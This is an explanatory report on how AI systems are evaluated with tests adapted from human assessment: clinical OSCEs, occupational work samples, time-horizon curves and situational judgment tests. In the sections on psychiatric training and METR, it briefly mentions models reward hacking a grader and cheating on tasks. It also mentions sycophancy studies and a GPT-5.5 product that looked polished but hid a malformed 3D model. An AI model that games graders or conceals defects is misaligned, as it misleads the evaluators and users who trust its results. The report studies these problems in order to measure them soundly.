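To compare AMIE fairly with people, researchers have to test both under the same conditions, but those conditions can suit one much better than the other. AMIE had no face on screen, so the physicians in the video study kept their cameras off. This removed one source of bias, although AMIE's synthetic voice still revealed that it was an AI. Turning the cameras off also hid the physicians' eye contact and facial expressions, which help to build trust. The ratings for empathy and rapport therefore compare AMIE with physicians whom the patient could not see.

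An earlier study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gave a stricter rule a larger role. It tested a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history by text but must not give individual medical advice, including any diagnosis, test or treatment. AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, and a supervising physician edits both and decides whether to send the message. The study used 60 scenarios. Two human comparison groups worked under the same ban on advice, one of 20 early-career physicians and the other of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. The actors had scripted instructions to ask questions anyway, including about their diagnosis.

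| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without forbidden advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The rule against giving patients advice may explain why physicians scored lower on diagnosis than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants they often supervise, and far lower than AMIE (second row). Physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong. Here they had to suppress that habit while typing, and they failed more than a quarter of the time (first row). AMIE's developers had built it to follow the rule, with a second component that checked every reply for advice and could rewrite it up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have been more familiar with this kind of restricted interview. They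 had also been in practice longer, which might explain part of their lead, although the study found no significant difference between the more and less experienced among them.

No group of physicians worked without the ban, so the study can't measure how much it lowered their performance. According to its abstract, the study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities". The physicians in the video study, who could give advice, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77% of cases. That study used different scenarios, doctors and graders, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the ban's effect, but it is a reminder that human scores depend on how an examination is set up. The 2025 result is good evidence that AMIE can take histories for a supervising physician, but much weaker evidence that it diagnoses better than a physician who is working normally.

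### The answer key in the scenario pack

*Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that formats without standard answers should suffer less from leaked test material. An OSCE has no single correct conversation, and no two consultations have the same wording, but the gastritis pack still contains an answer key with the probable diagnosis, two plausible alternatives, the recommended treatment and criteria worth 20 points.

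A model that had memorized the Lopez case from a leaked pack could therefore ask immediately about ibuprofen and bleeding, name gastritis and recommend a safer painkiller, earning many of the checklist points. It would gain less on the general scales, because it would still have to respond to whatever the actor said. The format therefore gives some protection against leaks, but this protection is greatest for the qualities that the checklist covers least.

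Most of the protection comes from keeping the packs secret and replacing them. The Lopez pack and its checklist are now public, so future models may train on them. New packs take time and money. For the AMIE video study, an organization with experience of human OSCEs wrote the scenarios, and US physicians checked each one. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), of the company Lumos, argue in *MEDPI* that examinations with actors cost too much to be more than occasional audits. They instead used language models to play the patients and grade the consultations, producing 7,097 conversations with nine models. Developers can also use such cheaply generated patients to train their models.

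Developers can also prepare for an examination without seeing any of its cases. While building the video version of AMIE, the Google researchers ran it through 20 older scenarios with a simulated patient and graded it with checklists much like those in the later examination. They concentrated on making it examine patients more actively and take more complete histories, both of which earned marks in the later examination. The physicians took part in the pilot too, but mainly to get used to the procedure and the software. Better histories are a sensible aim and this preparation wasn't cheating, but it gave AMIE more practice at this style of examination than a reader would assume from a high score alone.

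### Practice in simulated consultations

Medical students practice for OSCEs too. Voigt and colleagues built a trainer in which one language model plays the patient and another marks the student's performance against the checklist. Such practice is fine if it makes the student better with patients, but it becomes teaching to the test when the score rises more than the ability does. A study of psychiatric interviews gives some idea of how to tell when this has happened.

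In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, by having it interview simulated patients. The patients were drawn mainly from 48,243 psychiatric scenarios and a similar number of general medical ones. Another language model played the patient, whose mood and openness changed with the interviewer's behaviour, and a third graded the whole consultation. The small model produced several interviews for each scenario, and training made it more likely to behave as it had in the higher-graded interviews.

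The reward during training was:

R = 3 × clinical score − worst critical error − worst safety error − procedural errors

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1, and the reward can't go above 3 or below −6. Suppose an interview earns a clinical score of 0.7 but ends with a drug that is unsafe for the patient, which carries a penalty of 3. The reward is 3 × 0.7 − 3 = −0.9. An interview with a clinical score of only 0.4 but no errors earns 1.2. Interviews of 30 turns or more also lose points, up to one point at 40 turns.

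The researchers then compared the trained model with the original in an OSCE of 60 scenarios. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients, and each met both models in random order, at least 48 hours apart. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They gave the trained model the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%). The trained model averaged 3.04 out of 5 on the PACES scales, where 3 means satisfactory, compared with 2.32 for the original. It gave an appropriate list of possible diagnoses in 68.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the original. No human clinician took the examination for comparison.

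The training and the examination both graded history taking, diagnosis, treatment plans, the relationship with the patient and responses to emotion. The psychiatrists also had an answer key for each case. The researchers removed training scenarios that closely resembled the examination cases, but their filter compared short runs of characters and rejected a scenario only at a similarity of 0.9 or more, so it would catch a near copy but probably miss the same case described in different words.

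Even so, the model had learned something that worked outside its training environment. Psychiatrists took the place of the simulator, used a different interface, and could decide for themselves whether the model had done enough for them to reveal guarded information. But the size of the improvement depended heavily on who played the patient and who graded the model.

| Patient | Grader | Average gain in clinical score (0 to 1) | Standardized gain |
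|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language model | 0.34 | 2.11 |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 0.21 | 1.48 |
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | different scale | 0.71 |

The standardized gain is the average gain divided by how much the gain varies from pair to pair. Part of its fall in the last row may come from noise, because different psychiatrists graded the two transcripts in a pair, which makes the differences more variable. The first two rows are easier to compare because the grader is the same. The gain fell by more than a third when people replaced the simulated patients, although the change of interface may have contributed. In a larger set of 127 simulated cases, the gain in overall reward also fell by more than a third, from 0.270 to 0.165, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna replaced the Gemini grader, which came from the same model family as the grader used in training. Schmidgall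 and colleagues warn of circularity and of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from the grader without doing the job better.

The simulation was also a poor guide to where the model had improved. Across the 60 scenarios, the gains with simulated patients had almost no correlation with the gains that psychiatrists measured (0.09). In the 127 simulated cases, alliance and communication improved most, from 0.321 to 0.827. But in the OSCE, the psychiatrists who read the transcripts saw the largest improvement in questions about past medical history (1.21 points on the five-point scale) and only a small, nonsignificant one in fostering a relationship (0.20). The psychiatrists who played the patients, however, said that the trained model built rapport in 76.4% of encounters, compared with 56.4% for the original. The improvement in systematic questioning seems to have carried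 over well from the simulation, but the evidence is mixed on whether the improvement in relationships with patients did.

The trained model also conducted much longer interviews. With psychiatrists playing the patients, it took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original model. In simulation, the trained model had taken 16. Scenarios with longer interviews did not clearly show larger gains. The examination had no turn limit, whereas a student's OSCE station is timed and a real patient might leave well before 60 turns.

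## Work samples from real occupations

A work sample tests the kind of work, common to many jobs, where the customer pays for a result, such as a set of accounts or a floor plan, and never sees it being produced. The tester takes a task from a real job, supplies the materials, sets a time limit and grades the finished product, whereas an OSCE examiner grades mostly what the candidate does during the encounter.

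### From job analysis to grade

Employers use work samples to predict how an applicant would do in a job, and certifying bodies use them to decide who is competent in an occupation. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman describe how certifying bodies develop work samples in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Analysts survey people in the occupation to find out which activities are most important and most frequent. The results go into a blueprint that sets the weight of each area of the work, the type of task and the difficulty. Task writers follow the blueprint, and in Germany they work closely with industry. Examiners then compare the candidate's result with a fixed pass mark, such as 60%, or with the results of other candidates.

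In one German examination for office assistants, candidates find several files about customer complaints, analyze them in a spreadsheet and email their manager the results and proposed solutions. An examiner can grade the spreadsheet and the email without watching the candidate work. In one task from a US examination for dental assistants, candidates prepare instruments for sterilization. The examiner has to watch them do this, because badly cleaned instruments can look just like clean ones.

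Assessors who grade only the product miss luck, copying and unsafe shortcuts. A grade based only on the process doesn't show whether the result is useful, and it can penalize a candidate who works in an unusual but effective way. An AI system might well do this, for example by writing a program to fill in a spreadsheet.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example of how a finished product can hide defects. The brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A grader would have had to open the 3D file to notice these defects.

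### The OECD's trial of occupational examinations

Occupational examinations seem to be a ready source of work samples for AI because they come with materials, grading rules and a pass mark for people. The OECD chose 13 tasks from German and US examinations in six occupations. The tasks included welding a joint, giving a manicure, moving a partly paralyzed patient from bed to wheelchair and redesigning a kitchen tool.

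Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that in July 2022 the OECD asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI could do each occupational task. No AI system attempted the tasks. The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across the tasks. At least seven of the 12 agreed on nine tasks, judging four feasible and five infeasible.

The experts' ratings may have depended partly on the length of the task descriptions. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The experts were 35% confident about the manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confident about chemical hair waving, which had a thorough one. A manicure may be easier, but Kalamova also suspects that short descriptions made some tasks look simpler than they were. For example, one task was to make a 3D model, but the description didn't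 specify what the model should show.

In September 2022 the experts rated nine of the tasks again, this time on a separate scale for each capability, such as dexterity or language comprehension. They found the categories vague and the scales confusing. The OECD concluded that work tasks combine too many capabilities for experts to rate AI on them easily, and decided to look for other uses for the tasks. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* now describes a different method, which compares indicators of AI capability in nine domains with the requirements of each occupation.

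Both surveys took place before ChatGPT came out, so their results are dated evidence about expert prediction. They are little help in judging whether work samples suit AI systems, because nobody gave a system the work. Testers can give systems the actual work when it is done on a computer.

### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected work samples from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and chose the occupations with the highest total pay in each, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each one. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health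 Organization standards. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

The published results use 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which is too few for a stable score in any single occupation. Each model attempted every task three times. Three graders from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with a human expert's product without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognizable styles, and Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

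Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence. A loss also didn't necessarily mean the work was unusable. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated about 26% of the losing products bad and about 3% catastrophic, and preferred the model's version in 23% of cases.

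Appearance also affected the grades. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. A prompt that told the model to check its layout eliminated them, and the improved prompting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Presentation matters in office work, but five points of GPT-5's deficit had little to do with its knowledge of the occupation.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a win rate would save. An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was some 90 times faster than the expert. But it won only 39% of the time, and the expert would have to redo the rest:

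4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times faster than working without the model. The calculation assumes that the reviewer spots every inadequate product, and it leaves out the consequences of a catastrophic mistake that gets through.

### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks are based on real work, but experts wrote them for the test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers, mainly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought most of them from workers on the platform Upwork for an average of $41 each. They kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Each has a brief, input files and the professional's finished product. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and had cost a median of $200. One project was to make a 3D model and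 five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs.

Three evaluators compare the AI system's product with the professional's. The system passes if most of them judge its work at least as good and think a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers tried detailed rubrics for each project but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 passed four, so the ranking at the top depended on one or two projects. Evaluators found 45.6% of the AI products to be of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Most successes were in audio, images, report writing and data visualization.

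Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every product fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the products would agree about 94% of the time by chance.

Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Date | Best system | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
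| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) attributes the November figure to comparisons that Anthropic published. They also put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Part of the rise before November came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that, according to the developers, the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July the systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 cost more to run. These conditions are sensible for measuring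 maximum performance, but they mean that the table tracks models and their tools together.

The evaluators are still human. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate matched that of human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

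### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equaled or beat the human expert in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, close to the top score of 74% that Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026. It passed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, audio, 3D models, designs |
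| Brief | Complete | Complete |
| Graders know which product is human | No | Yes |
| Score | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects that most evaluators pass |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The kind of product probably matters more to AI performance than the length of the task. On GDPval, models won less often as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rose slightly with human working time. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a trained musician, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would have taken a person hours. Brand and Burnham note that AI systems are generally weaker at multimedia work than at text.

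Both tests give the system everything it needs, so the completeness of the brief explains little of the gap between the two. It does suggest that both overstate how well systems would do with a vaguer request. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

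GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could score a model differently even if their graders had identical opinions, because their pass standards differ. Suppose that for every task, one grader in three thinks the AI's product is as good as the human's. The model would score 33% on GDPval, which averages the comparisons, and zero on the Remote Labor Index, which requires a majority. Evaluators for the Index also know which product the professional made, because they use it as the reference, and this may make them harder on the AI's product.

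Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found a similar effect with work samples from its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average, and work at that level may be of little use to a manager. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

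### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts work samples of different lengths on one scale. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do each task. They then fit a curve to an AI model's successes and failures to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

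The curve resembles the item response formula for test questions, with human time in place of estimated difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. The 50% horizon is 13.8 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 3.79 doublings. For an 80% chance of success, s times the number of doublings must equal 1.386, so s is 1.386 / 3.79, or 0.366. For a four-hour task, H / t is 3.625, or 1.86 doublings, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.366 × 1.86)), or about 66%. A user who needs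 four successes out of five would therefore need to keep tasks to about an hour, although the model's headline figure is more than 14 hours.

METR's curve gives a 41% chance of success on a 29-hour task, which is twice as long as the 50% horizon. Remote Labor Index projects also average 29 hours, and Opus 4.6 passed 4.2% of them. The comparison is unfair to METR in some ways, because its tasks are largely software work and most are much shorter than 29 hours. But it shows that a time horizon is specific to a particular set of tasks and doesn't mean a model can do any job of that length.

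Long horizons are also hard to estimate. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so there was little data on longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's current figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, and adds that some later models have exceeded the range of the tasks or cheated on them.

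*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in a 2026 update called Time Horizon 1.1. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the current rate, they double roughly every three and a half months. Tasks that are hard to score do not fit easily into these figures, because the curve needs a clear success or failure for each attempt.

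### What drops out of the sample

A work sample has to fit in a package that every candidate can receive and a grader can assess. Much of an ordinary job does not. The 220 GDPval tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks that a US government database lists for the chosen occupations, about 14%. Some of the rest are missing only because the sample is small, but Patwardhan and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues also excluded whole kinds of work:

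- physical work, including local photography;
- talking with clients or colleagues, as in tutoring and project management;
- work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software;
- work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

The work samples also don't test whether a system can decide what needs doing, because the brief specifies it. They don't test whether it can revise a draft after a client's comments either, because it gets one brief and submits one set of files.

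Examinations for people have a milder version of the problem. Staneva and colleagues cite a review of German vocational training in which 60% of the assessment instruments tested occupation-specific skills and only 9% tested social skills such as communication. This gap matters less for trainees because those who pass have usually also spent years dealing with customers and colleagues at a company, while an AI system may have no such experience.

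The tasks missing from the test are not a random selection, so testers can't extrapolate to them from the score. Suppose that 40% of an accountant's week consists of work that can be packaged as test tasks, and a model matches experts on three quarters of it. The test then supports handing over at most 30% of the week. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model can find out what a client wants or persuade a colleague to correct a figure.

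## Situational judgment tests

In a situational judgment test (SJT), the test taker reads a few sentences describing a situation up to the moment of decision, then says what they would do or advise. The situation can involve an angry client or a colleague who wants to cut corners, whom a work sample leaves out because someone would have to play the part. A language model answers in seconds, so testers can ask about thousands of situations. But the scenario ends with the answer, and nobody acts on it.

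### How testers build and score an SJT

Developers of SJTs for people usually start by collecting critical incidents, which are real occasions when someone in the job did notably well or badly. They ask workers and supervisors what led up to each incident, what the person did and how it turned out. They then cut the story off just before the decision and ask people with varying experience how they would handle it. The replies become the response options, typically four to six. Each option has to look reasonable to somebody, or the item only tests whether candidates can recognize obviously bad answers.

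*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from policing. An officer has seized several small bags of drugs. Procedure requires weighing, labeling and recording each bag separately, which takes a long time, and a colleague suggests estimating the total weight instead.

The scoring key can be based on expert opinion or popular choice. For an expert key, experienced officers rate how effective each option is. For a consensus key, a large group takes the test, and an option earns more credit the more people choose it. The invented figures below show how the two keys can differ.

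| Option | Average expert rating (1–7) | Share of a large group choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Insist on weighing each bag | 6.5 | 55% |
| Ask the supervisor to decide | 5.0 | 10% |
| Weigh the bags alone and say nothing | 3.5 | 30% |
| Accept the estimate | 1.5 | 5% |

A candidate who weighs the bags alone to avoid the argument has chosen the option that the experts ranked third and the group ranked second. A scoring key based on the group's consensus gives credit for conventional answers, even when they are mistaken.

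The wording of the question matters as much as the scoring key. "What should one do?" tests knowledge of the best response, so it comes closer to measuring maximum performance. "What would you do?" requires respondents to predict their own behavior, so it is meant to measure typical performance. In people, answers to the first question depend more on reasoning ability, and answers to the second depend more on personality. Job applicants can also easily fake their answers to the second question by saying what they should do.

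It is strange to ask a chatbot "What would you do?" about a police scenario, because the model has no police experience to report on and has to invent some or play a character. "What should I do?" is much more natural, because users ask chatbots that every day.

### STAR: comparing a chatbot's advice with people's

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built an SJT called STAR around such requests for advice. It covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

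The researchers collected statements from published psychological questionnaires and had 260 after removing duplicates and filler. They dropped those that an adviser could not turn into a recommendation, such as "I can tell if people are lying", and kept 155. They then reworded each one as advice, so "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people try to put themselves in the other person's shoes. The rewording removes ambiguity about whose perspective to take. Under the original wording, if a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that puts itself in another's shoes might take the friend's side or the user's.

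Google's Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers also paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements. The checkers rejected 87% of these, compared with 8% in the normal run.

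For each scenario, ten other people then chose the preferable action, making about 23,000 choices in all. These raters came from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Finally, 25 models answered each scenario 20 times in their own words, and an LLM judge matched each answer to one of the two actions. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them.

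STAR thus has a consensus key, based on what people say someone should do. It can show that a model's advice differs from what people would recommend, but not whether people would follow that advice themselves. The prompt also required the models to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences, because without this instruction most of them often answered that both actions were possible. The scores therefore reflect forced choices, which may differ from the models' typical behavior. The human raters, by contrast, could call the two actions about the same, and did so 7% of the time.

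Taubenfeld and colleagues define three measures. A scenario's trait-positive rate (TPR) is the share of choices that go to the action showing the trait, such as the empathetic one. The distributional gap compares the human rate with the model's:

Gap = |TPR(human) − TPR(model)|

Directional alignment records only whether people and the model lean the same way. It is 1 if the following product is positive and 0 otherwise:

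(TPR(human) − 0.5) × (TPR(model) − 0.5)

Suppose a user asks whether to confront a rude neighbor. Five of ten people prefer the assertive action, and a model recommends it in 19 of 20 answers. The rates are 0.5 and 0.95, so the gap is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 when people are evenly split. With samples this small, a model with the same underlying rate as people would still show a gap of about 0.15 on average, so chance explains only part of the 0.45 gap.

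Directional alignment makes no sense for this scenario because the people lean neither way. The researchers calculate it only where at least 80% of people agree. It is a coarse measure even there. If nine of ten people prefer an action, a model that recommends it 11 times out of 20 gets full credit, and one that recommends it 9 times out of 20 gets none.

### Where the models departed from people

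Even some of the best models recommended the less popular action in 15–20% of scenarios where 80–90% of people agreed. These models did better where people were closer to unanimous. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance at the lower levels of agreement.

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. In another, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is. Nine of ten people advised hiding the fear, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. Claude's answer is harder to call a mistake because some leadership experts might prefer it, and a consensus key cannot show when the majority is wrong.

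Some of the apparent consensus is probably luck. If the public is evenly divided on a scenario, ten randomly chosen people will split 8–2 or more lopsidedly about 11% of the time, and the scenario will then count as one people agree on. All ten will agree only about once in 500 times. Failures on unanimous scenarios, like the Iceland trip, are therefore better evidence than failures on scenarios with 80% agreement.

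Even on scenarios where people were evenly split, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 answers favored the same action. This comparison reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because the human figure comes from ten different people. One person who answered the same question 20 times would probably be consistent too.

A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families and found that, on average, at least 83% of the models favored the same action, even where people were split. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been about 62%. A user who asks a second chatbot for another opinion will therefore often get the same one. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that a model with millions of users pushes all of them in the same direction, though they don't argue that a chatbot should copy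 the spread of public opinion.

### Police scenarios with a trait behind every option

Yost and colleagues instead used an SJT to draw up a personality profile. Psychologists wrote 20 police scenarios with six options each. Every option expresses one trait from HEXACO, a standard model of personality whose six dimensions are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. All six options are meant to be acceptable, so no scenario has a best answer. A test taker's profile depends on how often it picks each trait's option.

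OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned the 20 scenarios into a much larger set by varying features such as urgency, danger, time of day and the suspect's age. The psychologists noticed that some of the new options expressed several traits at once, which the researchers call trait bleed. They had a language model score how cleanly each option fitted its trait and rewrite the ones that scored too low. A psychologist and a patrol officer later rated a sample of 30 scenarios 3.83 out of 5 for realism, while one of the two LLM judges gave the same sample a 5.

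The answer options in the original items can differ more in motive than in action, and rewriting the items may not fix this. In one item, an officer finds a shop door pried open and has to decide whether to wait for backup. The honesty and conscientiousness options both have the officer secure the perimeter and wait, and they differ mainly in the reason given, which is fairness for the first and thoroughness for the second. A model's choice between them is therefore a measure of stated motives more than of actions, much like an answer on a personality questionnaire.

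A model took the test while playing personas, fictional police officers who each had a biography, a scene inspired by a police memoir and one of eight styles of policing. An authoritarian "Tough Cop" chose the conscientiousness option 40% of the time and the agreeableness option 7%. A friendly "Reciprocator" chose the conscientiousness option 8% of the time and the agreeableness option 27%. The main results come from Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. They are evidence about how a small model plays police officers, but reveal little about how a leading chatbot behaves without an assigned persona.

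### A response model for options without a right answer

Ordinary item response theory predicts the chance of a correct answer, and here no answer is correct. Yost and colleagues used a multidimensional nominal response model, which gives each persona a separate score on each trait and predicts which of several unordered options it will choose:

P(persona p chooses option k in scenario j) = exp(α(j,k) + a(j) × θ(p,k)) / Σ exp(α(j,m) + a(j) × θ(p,m))

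The sum runs over all six options m. The persona's score on the trait behind option k is θ(p,k), where 0 is average. The intercept α(j,k) is the option's appeal regardless of who is answering. The discrimination a(j) sets how strongly traits affect choices in scenario j.

Suppose a scenario has a discrimination of 1.5 and almost everyone likes the honesty option, which has an intercept of 2, while the other five options have intercepts of −0.4. A persona with average scores on all six traits has a 69% chance of choosing the honesty option and a 6% chance of choosing the conscientiousness option. If the persona's conscientiousness rises to 1, its chance of choosing the conscientiousness option rises to 23%, but the honesty option still leads with 57%, so the trait clearly affects the answer but the scenario matters more.

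The real data look similar. Yost and colleagues fitted the model to 250 personas and 150 scenarios. Differences between scenarios accounted for 38.9% of the variance in responses, and average differences between personas for 3.75%. The remaining 57.3% includes both noise and how particular personas react to particular scenarios, which the analysis did not separate. Every trait except emotionality significantly predicted the choice of the matching option, five of the six in all. This is weak support for the test, because the researchers had estimated the trait scores from such choices.

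Comparing the SJT with other tests provides better evidence. Across 500 personas, agreeableness on the SJT predicted scores on EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, better than agreeableness on a standard HEXACO questionnaire did (correlations of 0.70 and 0.51). However, EmoBench is also a written test, so this result doesn't show that the SJT predicts behavior outside written tests.

### Questionnaires and behavior

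A questionnaire takes even less work than an SJT. The tester asks the model how strongly it agrees with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion" and adds up the ratings. If these self-reports predicted behavior, testers would not need to write thousands of scenarios.

STAR can test this directly because each scenario comes from a questionnaire statement. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the 25 models to rate the statements and compared the ratings with the models' advice. They used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When one action is clearly right, even a model with a strong tendency the other way should recommend it, so a mismatch would reveal little.

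All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is hard to interpret because the middle of a rating scale need not correspond to half of the invented scenarios. The rankings are more informative. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often did not show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes coincided with less of the matching advice.

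Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, reached a similar conclusion with tasks from psychology laboratories. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the habit of giving in to a user's opinion). In the risk test, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

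Part of the problem may be that the questionnaires are too broad. In people, too, general personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with any specific behavior. In a follow-up study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the exact behavior that the next task would measure, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behavior averaged 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about as strong as the correlation between people's intentions and their actions. The broad traits still did not predict the models' behavior.

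But a model can read its earlier answers and act to match them. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a reliable positive correlation. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Self-reports can therefore be useful for some behaviors in some models, but a tester has to measure the behavior first to find out which.

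### Do human constructs carry over to AI?

The poor results for questionnaires fit a broader objection that empathy and conscientiousness may not be the right terms for describing a language model. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. First, a model's answers can change with details as small as the order of the questions, so they may not reflect a trait. Second, behavior that indicates a construct in people may not indicate it in a model. For example, quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones and are not considered more intelligent for it.

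An experiment by Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, supports the second doubt. They changed models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken one personality trait at a time, and measured the effect partly with open-ended SJTs. Strengthening one trait also shifted others. Traits are related in people too, but the pattern of these shifts did not match the human one. These artificial changes may not resemble the ordinary differences between models, so the result is suggestive at best.

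One reply is to treat constructs only as regular patterns in behavior. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) does this with sycophancy, which it defines as a tendency to put agreement with the user above the truth.

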